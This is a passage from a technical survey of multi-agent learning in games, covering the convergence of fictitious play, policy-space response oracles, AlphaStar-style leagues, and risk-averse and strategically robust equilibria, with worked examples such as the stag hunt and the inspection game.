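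The equilibrium shares are 3/7 for row 1 and 2/7 for column 1. After 16 rounds, the row player's average guarantees 1/8, just short of the security value of 1/7. Nine rounds later the guarantee is lower again, because the row player has stayed with row 1 for too long. Each new round moves the average by less than the one before, so these swings eventually shrink. But the opponent's average also takes longer to change enough to make a player switch, so the row player plays row 1 for 4 rounds, row 2 for 9, row 1 for 12 and row 2 for 19.

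Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages of the players' choices approach equilibrium, but it doesn't apply to their latest choices, which here are always a single row and a single column. Getting a safe policy from fictitious play therefore requires keeping the average.

The theorem also doesn't extend to general-sum games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample, a variation on rock-paper-scissors. In one version, a win scores 1, while a loss or a tie scores 0. One player starts with rock and the other with scissors, and each keeps its current move when two look equally good. They then cycle through the six combinations in which somebody wins, with the loser switching each time. The first eight stretches between switches last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Each new stretch makes up about a third of the whole history,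 so the averages keep swinging and never reach equilibrium.

A few general-sum games are easier to solve. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that fictitious play converges in *potential games*, where one shared function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action. Even in these games, convergence takes exponential time in the worst case.

### How slowly the averages converge

Robinson's proof implies that the gap to equilibrium after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m + n − 2)) when the players have m and n options. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds in a two-by-two game and 262,144 times as many in a ten-by-ten game. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, which would mean that four times as many rounds are enough to halve the bound whatever the game's size.

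For a long time, the answer seemed to depend on how ties are broken. When two options are equally good, fictitious play doesn't specify which one a player picks. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) showed that if an adversary breaks the ties, the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/n) in a game where the row player scores 1 if both players pick the same number out of n. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved that Karlin's rate does hold in this game if players always break ties in favour of the option listed first.

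Fictitious play can converge slowly even when ties are not broken adversarially. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-by-ten game in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first step. Halving the gap in that game takes about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, again without ties.

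Mathematicians built these worst cases on purpose, but fictitious play is also slow in rock-paper-scissors, where the players' average strategies spiral in towards equal shares of the three moves. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) reduces the overshooting by looking one reply ahead. A player first works out the opponent's best response to the player's own average strategy. It adds that response to the opponent's history as if it had already happened, then best-responds to the opponent's new average.

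Anticipatory fictitious play takes two best responses per round instead of one. In rock-paper-scissors, its gap shrinks like 1/t, while under ordinary fictitious play with random tie-breaking the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√t. Cloud and colleagues proved the faster rate only for two narrow families of games, and in general the method has the same worst-case bound as the original. But it also did well on 1,000 random 30-by-30 games. When the two methods were compared after equal numbers of best responses, the anticipatory version was ahead in half the games after about six responses and in essentially all of them after 130.

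Fictitious play can also work in games with many states. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents fictitious-play rules that converge in zero-sum Markov games without coordination between the players. In one version, the players don't know the payoffs or how the state changes, and learn only from experience and each other's actions.

### Why beating the latest opponent is not enough

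Another option is to drop the average and train each new version of an agent to beat the last one. This works in what Cloud and colleagues call *transitive* games, where some ways of playing are better than others and each improvement takes the agent closer to the best.

Training each version of an agent against the previous one fails in *cyclic* games, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock. The next version learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth returns to rock. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who looked only at that score would see constant success. But each version also loses every game to an opponent that always plays the move that beats it, so later versions are just as exploitable as the first.

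Training against the whole history breaks the loop. Once the history contains equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors, no reply earns more than 0 against it.

In real games, players can improve their general skill, but no single strategy beats all the others. A StarCraft player can get better at controlling an army but must still choose between an early attack, a strong defence and rapid expansion, each of which may beat one of the others. An agent therefore has to keep improving without forgetting how to beat strategies that its recent opponents have stopped using.

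### Fictitious play with neural networks

To use fictitious play in a large game, a learner needs an approximate best response and a way to store the average of its past policies. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver's *fictitious self-play* (2015) learns the best response by reinforcement learning and the average policy by supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

In a game with several steps, an average of policies has to account for how often each policy reaches a given decision. Suppose a poker player mixes two policies equally by picking one at the start of each game. One policy always reaches a certain decision and bets there, while the other reaches it in one game out of ten and folds. The mixture therefore bets on ten of every eleven visits to that decision, whereas a policy that gave the two actions equal weight would bet on only half of them.

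Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, give the correct weight for the newest best response in a given situation:

λ = α x_new / [ (1 − α) x_old + α x_new ]

Here x_new is the probability that the player's own choices lead to that situation under the new policy, and x_old is the same probability under the old average. In iteration k, the mixing share α is usually 1/k. In the poker example, α is 1/2. If the folding policy is the new one, x_new is 1/10 and x_old is 1, so λ is 1/11.

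*Neural fictitious self-play* (2016) gives each player two neural networks. The first learns a best response by reinforcement learning. The second learns to imitate a sample of the actions the first has chosen over the whole of training, so it approximates the average policy without storing every past version. During training, the player follows the second network in most games and the first in a small share of them. After training, the player uses the second network.

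These methods require a simulator or a safe way to play many games. Chen and colleagues study what to do with only a fixed set of recorded games. In their rock-paper-scissors example, the recorded players chose rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. An agent that imitates these players loses to paper, while one that learns the best reply to them always plays paper and loses to scissors.

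Chen and colleagues' method gives some recorded games more weight than others, so that the data look as if they came from a different opponent. The agent can then best-respond to a series of imagined opponents without playing any new games. This fails if the records cover too little of the game. In a second dataset, one player has an extra move that works exactly like rock, but the records show it only against scissors, so it looks unbeatable and a naive learner plays it every time. The method therefore uses a learning rule that penalises actions with little data, which reduced exploitability to a low level in this example.

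### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past best response equal weight, however weak it was. In the 2017 paper that measured the laser-tag agents' losses with unfamiliar partners, Lanctot and colleagues also introduced a more general method, *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. It treats whole policies as the options in a small game, in a loop of four steps:

1. Play every policy in the current population against every other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
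2. Choose a mixture over the policies in the table, for example an equilibrium of the small game.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 1.

The "oracle" is the procedure that finds the best response in step 3, usually reinforcement learning. If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy, the agent trains against its latest copy, and if it weights all the policies equally, the loop is a form of fictitious play.

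Training against an equilibrium mixture solves rock-paper-scissors in a few passes. If the population starts with rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the game between rock and paper is to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. The table then holds all three moves, and its equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3. No new policy earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the loop can stop. Training against the latest version alone finds the same three policies but then keeps cycling through them.

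PSRO finds an equilibrium of a finite game when the best responses are exact. If no policy in the full game can do better than the game's value against either side's mixture, neither side can gain by changing, so the mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game. If some policy can do better, the loop adds it. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the loop eventually stops.

The process can take impractically long, though, because even modest games have an enormous number of deterministic policies. The payoff table also takes more computation to fill in as the population grows. In a symmetric game, a population of 50 policies has 1,225 pairs to test, each over many games, and adding one more policy creates another 50 pairs.

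### Leagues and exploiters

AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat professional players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used a related approach. DeepMind trained a *league* of agents that included frozen copies of earlier versions. The main agents played against each other and against these copies, with more games against opponents that still beat them than against those they had already mastered.

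Other agents in the league had a narrower job. A *main exploiter* trained only to beat the current main agents, so it could specialise in one odd strategy that worked against them. The main agents then met that strategy in training and had to learn to counter it. *League exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. The developers reset exploiters from time to time so that they could find new weaknesses.

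A league makes Littman's challenger test part of training. Littman froze a policy, trained an opponent to beat it and recorded the result, whereas in a league the agent also learns from the defeat. Exploiters also help in cyclic games, because they can bring back a strategy that the main agents no longer use and may have forgotten how to beat.

But no theorem guarantees that a league of this kind finds and fixes every weakness in its main agents. They learn to handle the attacks that the exploiters find during training.

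### Choosing opponents and environments together

An agent can also overfit to the places where it trains. A laser-tag agent that has learned to beat every opponent in an open arena may still lose to some of them in a maze.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses opponents and environments together for two-player zero-sum games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of environments where the training agent has shown high regret. When a new environment comes up, MAESTRO estimates the agent's regret there against a particular opponent and, if the regret is high, adds the environment to that opponent's collection. Training then draws on these pairs of opponents and environments.

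A small example shows why the pairing matters. Suppose the agent's regret is:

| | Maze | Open field |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Opponent 2 | 6 | 0 |

On average, opponent 1 causes more regret than opponent 2, and the maze causes more than the open field. A designer who chose the opponent and environment separately would therefore train the agent against opponent 1 in the maze, where its regret is 4. But the agent has most to learn against opponent 2 in the maze, where its regret is 6. Samvelyan found the same kind of mismatch when estimating regret for every opponent in the population on 16 random environments.

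Samvelyan used MAESTRO to train agents for laser tag and car racing. As training went on, it chose laser-tag levels with more walls and racetracks with more sharp turns, although nobody had programmed it to make them harder in those ways. The tests included Formula 1 tracks and levels designed by people, none of which had appeared in training.

Impossible levels produce no regret, so MAESTRO doesn't fill training with them. But calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible reply to each opponent in each environment, which is what the agent is trying to learn. MAESTRO therefore has to estimate regret, and a poor estimate can lead it to train the agent on the wrong pairs of opponent and environment.

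### What approximate best responses lose

In small zero-sum games, a linear program finds an equilibrium exactly, minimax-Q converges to the correct values, the average strategies in fictitious play approach an equilibrium, and PSRO ends at one. These guarantees are weaker with neural networks, which only approximate the values and best responses.

Errors in the values are easier to analyse. *Value function approximation in zero–sum Markov games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) extended error bounds from single-agent problems to zero-sum Markov games. The usual form of such a bound assumes that every state's estimated value is within ε of the truth and that the agent knows the rewards and how the state changes. If the agent solves each state's payoff table using those estimates, its guaranteed total reward is at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the best possible, where γ is the discount factor. An error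 of 0.01 can lower the guaranteed total by up to 0.18 with the discount factor of 0.9 from Littman's soccer game, and by nearly 2 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Researchers also use best responses to measure how far players are from equilibrium, and approximate best responses can underestimate that distance. Chen and colleagues use a measure called *NashConv*, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero at equilibrium. If the best responses a learner finds for the two players would gain δ in total, and each is within ε of the true best, then the true NashConv is at most δ + 2ε.

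The measurement is exact when the best responses are exact, because ε is then zero, but ε is usually unknown when a neural network learns the responses. If a PSRO loop stops because the newest policy can't beat the mixture, the mixture may be close to equilibrium, or the learner may have missed a winning reply. The same two explanations apply when a league's exploiters stop succeeding. Superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that researchers trained specifically to beat them.

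Fictitious play tolerates some error in its best responses. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies still approach equilibrium if the errors shrink to zero over time, but may only get close to one if the errors stay at a fixed size. Deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the errors shrink.

Even an exact equilibrium protects an agent only in the game it has solved. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to remove some of a player's legal actions, as a broken motor or a withdrawn software feature might. In one test, a neural fictitious self-play agent playing a small poker game with ten cards lost an average of 0.13 a hand before the attack, 0.89 when actions were removed at random, and 1.89 when the adversary chose which ones to remove.

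Kujur also found that fictitious self-play agents did not recover when they kept training under the same restrictions. This may reflect the restrictions rather than a failure to learn, because a player with fewer options may have a lower security value however well it plays. To know how much of the loss better training could prevent, one would have to solve the restricted game and compare the agent's result with the most it could still guarantee.

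## Limiting how far the imagined opponent may depart from expected behaviour

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that expects equilibrium play and an agent that prepares for the worst can use the same policy. In other games, the two assumptions can lead to very different behaviour. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts hare gets 2, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Suppose an agent expects its partner to hunt stag 90% of the time. It hunts stag if it trusts that figure completely, since doing so is worth 3.6 on average, but hunts hare if it prepares for the worst.

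Neither answer is very satisfying. The figure may be wrong, but it would have to be very wrong for the partner never to hunt stag. The designer can instead let the imagined opponent depart from expected behaviour by a limited amount. The restricted Nash response did this in zero-sum games, using a model of one particular opponent. The methods below also work in general-sum games, and usually take the expected behaviour from an equilibrium, so that every player guards against departures by the others.

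### A hard limit

The simplest limit lets the adversary move at most r of the probability from stag to hare. Stag is then worth 4(0.9 − r) at worst, which falls below 2 once r exceeds 0.4. An agent hunts stag if it allows for an error of 30 percentage points, but hare if it allows for 50.

In this example, the agent got its 90% from somewhere outside the game. When all the players are learning, their expectations have to come from one another's policies. Lanzetti and colleagues define a *strategically robust equilibrium* as a set of policies in which each player i chooses the policy pⁱ that achieves

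max over pⁱ of min over σ in B(p⁻ⁱ, r) of Uⁱ(pⁱ, σ)

Here p⁻ⁱ is the other players' policies, B(p⁻ⁱ, r) is the set of all behaviour within distance r of them, and Uⁱ is player i's expected payoff. When r = 0, the solution is a Nash equilibrium. When r is large enough to cover everything the others could do, the players use their security strategies. In the stag hunt, (stag, stag) remains an equilibrium of this kind until r reaches 1/2, and (hare, hare) is one for every r.

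Lanzetti and colleagues measure the distance between policies by *optimal transport*. This distance is the least work needed to turn one policy's action probabilities into the other's, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The designer decides how far apart the actions are. If all different actions are 1 apart, r is the amount of probability the adversary can move. But a designer might place a driver's usual speed at distance 1 from a slightly higher speed and distance 2 from a reckless one. With r = 0.2, the adversary could then move 20% of the probability from the usual speed to the slightly higher one, or 10% to the reckless one.

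With three or more players, the set B also contains coordinated behaviour by the other players. In the three-player vote, for example, the two opponents could switch together.

A strategically robust equilibrium exists for every r under the same conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium in random policies. Finding one in a finite game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that both problems belong to the complexity class PPAD. However, computer scientists don't expect a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria. Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that robustness may make the computation easier, because a linear program can find security strategies quickly.

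The problem gets no harder even though B contains infinitely many policies. The proof replaces the hard limit with a penalty of λ for each unit of distance, so the adversary may change the others' actions in any way but incurs this penalty. The agent chooses λ together with its own policy, and a single linear program solves for both. For the stag hunter, the optimal λ is 4, which is the amount the agent loses when its partner switches from stag to hare.

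The limit r makes a large difference in the earlier example of a car approaching a family at the roadside. The Nash equilibrium in which the car maintains speed and the family waits lasts only up to r = 0.03. Above that, it is replaced by one in which the car slows down and the family waits. A second Nash equilibrium, in which the car stops and the family crosses, disappears at r = 0.11. From there up to 0.65, slowing down and waiting is the only equilibrium. At 0.66 and above, the car stops and the family still waits.

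Lanzetti and colleagues think most human drivers would slow down, and slowing down does earn the car more on average than maintaining speed, even if only 3% of families cross when they should wait. The car's designer doesn't need to know r precisely, since any value from 0.11 to 0.65 gives the same policy.

### When caution raises everyone's payoff

Protection against unexpected behaviour normally costs something when the others behave as expected. In several of Lanzetti and colleagues' games, however, all the players earned more when they were all somewhat cautious. One of these is the inspection game, in which a worker chooses whether to shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The worker's payoff comes first:

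| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The worker's average payoff is 5 and the employer's is −2.5. If r is 0.1, the worker allows for 10 percentage points more inspection than expected, so shirking stops being attractive once the expected inspection rate passes 40%. The employer allows for 10 points more shirking than expected, so it always inspects if it expects a shirking rate above 40%. In the new equilibrium both rates are 40%, and the average payoffs rise to 5.4 for the worker and −1.4 for the employer.

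The same thing happened when two players each chose whether to pay for something both would enjoy. In a traffic game where a new bridge slows everyone down, caution shortened both players' journeys.

Competing firms can all earn more when each guards against a limited departure from its rivals' expected output. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. A firm that guards against its rival producing 3 units more than expected behaves as if each of its own units cost 3 to make. If both firms do this, each makes 3 units, the price is 6, and each earns 18. If both guard against 6 extra units, each makes 2 units and earns only 16 again. Lanzetti and colleagues found higher profits for every firm in simulations with four firms and three markets.

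The cautious firms have moved towards what a cartel would do, and customers pay 6 instead of 4. Customers are not players in this game, so "everyone's payoff" does not include theirs, only the payoffs the designer wrote down.

No theorem guarantees that robustness improves cooperation in general. Whether it does depends on whether the cautious action also helps the other players. In the inspection game, a cautious worker works more, which benefits the employer, but in the stag hunt, a cautious hunter abandons the joint hunt.

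### A penalty instead of a limit

A hard limit lets the adversary choose any behaviour within a set and rules out everything else. The alternative is to allow any behaviour but penalise the adversary more for less expected behaviour. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025) derives such an adversary by starting from a risk-averse player.

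A *risk measure* ρ gives each uncertain payoff X a number, with higher numbers for worse prospects. It is *convex* if it meets three conditions:

- If X never pays more than Y, then X is at least as risky as Y.
- Adding a certain payment m lowers the risk by m.
- A blend of two prospects is no riskier than the same blend of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

Föllmer and Schied proved in 2002 that, when there are finitely many outcomes, every such measure has the form

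ρ(X) = max over p of [ E_p(−X) − D(p) ]

where E_p is the average under probabilities p, and D(p) is a penalty. A player who is cautious in this fairly broad sense therefore acts as if an adversary were choosing the probabilities and paying D for its choice.

In a game, the uncertainty comes from the other players. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' policies and R₁ for player 1's payoff table. Player 1 then values its policy at

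min over p₁ of [ π₁′R₁p₁ + (1/τ₁) D₁(p₁, π₂) ]

The adversary replaces player 2's policy π₂ with p₁, and D₁ measures how far apart the two are. The number τ₁ is player 1's *risk aversion*. As τ₁ grows, the penalty shrinks and the adversary can move further from π₂, until player 1 is preparing for the worst case. As τ₁ approaches zero, player 1 maximises its expected payoff. Player 1 is averse only to the randomness of other players. If players also disliked the randomness in their own policies, the game might have no equilibrium.

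A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p ln(p/q) over all actions, where q is the expected probability of an action and p is the one the adversary chooses. It gives the *entropic* risk measure. The minimum then has a simple formula, and for always hunting stag beside the 90% partner it is

−(1/τ) ln(0.9e^(−4τ) + 0.1)

| Risk aversion τ | Chance that the imagined partner hunts hare | Value of hunting stag |
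|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.60 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 3.01 |
| 1 | 86% | 2.15 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 1.15 |

Hare is always worth 2, so it becomes the better choice once τ exceeds (1/2) ln 9, or about 1.10. The values in the last column include the penalty. At τ = 1, the imagined partner is so unreliable that hunting stag would earn only 0.57 on average, but the penalty for departing so far from the expected 90% adds 1.58.

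The comparison so far is between always hunting stag and always hunting hare, but an agent may also randomise. Mazumdar and colleagues describe two ways to value a random policy. The agent can work out the risk of each action separately and average the results, in which case it switches abruptly from stag to hare at τ = 1.10. Or it can value the policy as a whole, so that the adversary has to choose one set of probabilities against the entire mixture and the agent can hedge. An agent of this second kind starts to mix once τ passes 0.55. It hunts stag 55% of the time at τ = 1 and 27% of the time at τ = 2, and it never gives up stag completely. Mazumdar and colleagues concentrate on the second version because it is easier to analyse.

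*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hard limit is a special case of a penalty, one that is zero inside the allowed set and infinite outside it. The entropic penalty, however, doesn't correspond to any hard limit. If every payoff in the stag hunt is doubled, the hard limit at which hare becomes better is still 0.4, but the critical level of risk aversion halves to 0.55. A value of τ can therefore be interpreted only if the units of the reward are known.

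The entropic penalty also can't protect the agent against actions it expects its partner never to take. If the agent expects its partner to hunt stag every time, any chance of the partner hunting hare carries an infinite penalty, so the agent hunts stag however risk-averse it is. Lanzetti and colleagues chose optimal transport partly to avoid this, because it lets their adversary use actions that nobody plays in equilibrium.

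### Learning the equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues instead account for unexpected actions by assuming that players make mistakes. In a *quantal response*, a player is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. The usual method is to subtract εν(π) from a player's payoff, where ν(π) is large for policies that concentrate on a few actions and ε sets how noisy the player is. With a suitable ν, every action keeps some probability, so the entropic adversary can make any of them more likely.

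A *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy, when each player's payoff includes both the adversary and the noise term. Combining the two can make equilibria easy to compute in every game, which neither can do alone.

To compute one, Mazumdar and colleagues give each of the n players its own adversary, which makes a game of 2n players. With two players the payoffs are:

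Player 1: π₁′R₁p₁ + (1/τ₁) D₁(p₁, π₂) − ε₁ν₁(π₁)

Adversary 1: −π₁′R₁p₁ − (1/τ₁) D₁(p₁, π₂) + ξ₁ν₂(π₂)

The payoffs for player 2 and adversary 2 are defined in the same way, with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped. The last term in the adversary's payoff is there for the proof and doesn't affect what the adversary does, because it doesn't depend on p₁. ξ₁ is the smallest number that makes the adversary's payoff a convex (upward-curving) function of π₂. For some choices of penalty and noise, ξ₁ is 1/τ₁.

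All four then learn by any *no-regret* method, meaning one whose average regret against the best fixed policy shrinks to zero. In general-sum games, the averages of such learners needn't approach a Nash equilibrium. Here, however, the two players' average policies approach a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium if D₁ and D₂ are jointly convex and

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂

The condition comes from adding up payoffs. Adversary 1 loses whatever player 1 gains through R₁ and D₁, so their payoffs sum to ξ₁ν₂(π₂) − ε₁ν₁(π₁). The other pair's payoffs sum to ξ₂ν₁(π₁) − ε₂ν₂(π₂). If the second sum is multiplied by a weight w and added to the first, the total is concave in both policies when wξ₂ ≤ ε₁ and ξ₁ ≤ wε₂. Some w satisfies both inequalities exactly when ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂.

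When the four players' total payoff is concave, averaging the history of play never lowers it. Averaging also never raises what any player would have earned by switching to a fixed policy, because those payoffs are convex. No-regret learners end up with a history in which no player would have gained by such a switch, so no player gains by switching from the average policies either, and those policies form an equilibrium.

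The condition no longer depends on the payoff tables, so the same levels of risk aversion and noise work in every two-player game with finitely many actions, which is the method's main attraction. But the required noise can be large. If ξ is 1/τ and both players have a risk aversion of 0.5, then two equally noisy players each need an ε of 2. With the standard noise term, even a risk-neutral player would then pick an action worth 2 over one worth 4 about 27% of the time. With more players, each player's noise must be at least the sum of the corresponding ξ terms for all the others.

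#### Does it resemble human behaviour?

Mazumdar and colleagues compared these equilibria with data from 13 laboratory versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. For every version, they found levels of risk aversion and noise that satisfied the condition and reproduced people's average play to within 1%.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the parameters were chosen separately for each game, after seeing the data. With two choices per player, two numbers describe average play in a game, and the model has four parameters with which to match them, a risk-aversion and a noise setting for each player. The fit shows that the condition allows realistic behaviour. Predicting play in a new game with parameters from an old one would be a much harder test.

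They also ran a small demonstration on a grid with a cliff, where two agents had to reach their goals and moved less reliably when they were close together. In one run, an agent with more risk aversion and less noise stayed far from the cliff and didn't try for its goal. In another, with less risk aversion and more noise, it reached the goal while its neighbour waited for the path to clear. Since both settings changed at once, the runs can't separate the effect of risk aversion from that of noise. The demonstration also didn't test either agent with an unfamiliar partner.

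#### When there is only one equilibrium

A learner that can find an equilibrium may still find a different one from its future partners. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, give conditions that rule this out for two players. The equilibrium is unique if the four-player game is *strictly monotone*. To state this, let z be a list of all four policies and F(z) the list of slopes of each player's cost with respect to its own policy. Strict monotonicity means that

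(z − z′)′(F(z) − F(z′)) > 0

for any two different lists z and z′. This extends to several players the idea that a bowl-shaped function has only one lowest point. Enough noise can make the condition hold for many common penalties, and once again the payoff tables cancel out.

Without enough noise, several equilibria can remain. With risk-neutral players and ε = 0.5, the stag hunt has three, in which both players hunt stag about 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. A little risk aversion doesn't remove the 98% and 2% equilibria, so the cross-play problem remains, where each agent has learned a sensible habit but not the same one.

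Zhang and Mazumdar also prove that a form of Q-learning converges in games that go on indefinitely, but only for a small enough discount factor:

γ ≤ α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂))

Here α measures how strongly monotone the game is, L measures how steep the penalty is, and A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions. If α equals L and both players have four actions, γ can be at most 1/9, far below the 0.9 that Littman's soccer players used. A learner with γ in the proven range would give little weight to rewards beyond its next move.

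### Tests with perturbed and unfamiliar partners

Gonzales and colleagues extend these equilibria to games with too many states to list. Their algorithm describes each state and joint action by d features and estimates future reward as a weighted sum of these features. It is *optimistic*, meaning it adds a bonus to combinations it has rarely tried, much as R-Max does. In each state it solves for an approximate risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

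They measure regret as the most any player could have gained in each episode by changing its policy, after the adjustments for risk and noise. Over K episodes of H steps, the total is with high probability at most

Õ( L B √(K d³ H³) ) + K H ( e₁ + L(e₂ + e₃) )

where B is the largest possible value, L is how much the environment-risk calculation can magnify an error, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ come from estimating the risk in the environment, estimating the risk from other players, and solving for the equilibrium.

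The first part, averaged over episodes, shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The second part shrinks only if the three errors do. The bound's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the number of states, but it assumes that rewards and state changes are linear in the chosen features.

A second result, proved by Gonzales and colleagues, is that their equilibrium moves by at most a fixed multiple of any error in the payoffs. A rule that selects the better Nash equilibrium lacks this stability. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose the first option, a if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The rule switches from the first option to the second as a rises past 1, so a tiny error in an estimated payoff can reverse both policies. Gonzales and colleagues treat their equilibrium as unique by construction, but the stag hunt with little noise shows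 that it isn't unique in every setting. Their result therefore needs something like Zhang and Mazumdar's monotonicity conditions.

The experiments began with a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, where agents collected resources and then met to settle their payoffs, which were the same as in the stag hunt above. The paper reverses the scale of its risk-aversion symbol between the theory and the experiments, so this report describes risk aversion in words. In self-play, the least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned team returns of about 60, while the most risk-averse agents settled on hare and earned about 20.

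Gonzales and colleagues then made the partner take a fixed action some of the time, such as moving in one direction. The most risk-averse agents kept nearly all of their return, while the returns of the stag hunters fell sharply. But these results are percentages of what each agent earned with an undisturbed partner, so an agent can keep a high percentage and still have a low return. An agent that starts at 60 would have to lose two-thirds of its return to fall to the 20 that the cautious agent earns when its partner is undisturbed.

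The results from Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game, are more encouraging, because caution lowered returns only slightly in self-play. All the risk-averse versions ended with similar returns, at least as good as those of an algorithm that solves for Nash equilibria. When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the Nash-based, risk-neutral and least risk-averse agents all kept less than 40%.

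In a last test, agents trained by different algorithms cooked with partners they had not trained with. The risk-averse agents nearly always earned at least as much as their partners, and at moderate levels of risk aversion they earned two to three times as much as Nash-based partners. This is a strange comparison for a cooperative game. Deliveries reward the whole team, so the gap presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as loading a pot. It shows which agent did more of the rewarded work, but not whether the pair served more soup than another pair would have. The risk-neutral agents did about as well as the Nash-based ones, which suggests that risk aversion mattered more than noise.

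*Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) adapts the same idea to very large populations. Its adversary changes the probabilities of different starting conditions, such as how many people already have a disease.

### The cost in data

A learner that doesn't know the game has to sample it. Mazumdar and colleagues' method for unknown Markov games needs samples of every joint action in every state, so the amount of data it needs grows with the product of the players' action counts. For example, five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

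Shi and colleagues avoid this with fictitious uncertainty sets. Earlier work on robust Markov games defined a separate set of possible next-state distributions for every joint action. Shi and colleagues first average over the other agents' policies, then define one set for each state and each of the agent's own actions. With total variation as the distance, agent i prepares for any next-state distribution reachable by moving at most σᵢ of the probability mass. The agent therefore faces a single adversary that represents both the environment and the other players.

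Their algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the *sum* of the action counts, which is 50 in the example above. With S states, H steps, Aᵢ actions for agent i and a permitted error of ε, the two bounds are as follows, leaving out logarithms and a factor that both share:

| | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Earlier sets, one per joint action | S H³ × (product of the Aᵢ) / ε² |
| Fictitious sets, one per own action | S H⁶ × (sum of the Aᵢ) / ε⁴ |

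The new bound grows faster than the old one as the permitted error shrinks or the game gets longer. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples instead of four. With ten steps, ten actions per agent and an error of 0.1, the new bound is about 50 times larger than the old one for five agents. It is smaller from seven agents on, and a thousand times smaller at ten. The two bounds apply to different kinds of game, so this comparison is only a rough guide to when the method needs fewer samples.

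The algorithm also finds a *robust coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a weaker solution than a robust Nash equilibrium. The agents draw their policies together from a shared distribution, and none of them would gain by committing to its own policy before the draw. Shi and colleagues prove that robust Nash equilibria exist too, but give no efficient way to learn them. Relying on a shared draw is a drawback for an agent that will meet strangers, who have no access to it.

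The sets also cover only shifts in the next state and leave the immediate reward at its expected value, so they help only when the partner's behaviour changes what happens later. In a single stag hunt, which has no next state, they would give no protection against a partner who switches to hare.

### Choosing the limit

None of these methods determines how much freedom the designer should give the adversary. The theorems either hold for any limit or require only that it be large enough to make the equilibrium unique or easy to compute. That requirement comes from computational needs and isn't based on how the agent's partners will behave.

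One could choose the level that gives the players the highest reward. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this level is easy to find. Two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for its own effort. When the target is at distance 1 and the noise parameter is 1, each robot pushes with an average force of 1/(3 − τ/2).

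| Risk aversion τ | Average force per robot | Average payoff, apart from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.100 |
| close to 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 |

Risk-neutral robots push too little because each relies on the other. Some risk aversion corrects this, but too much makes them use more effort than the extra accuracy justifies. The best level of risk aversion is 1, where the average force also matches what a planner would choose for both robots together.

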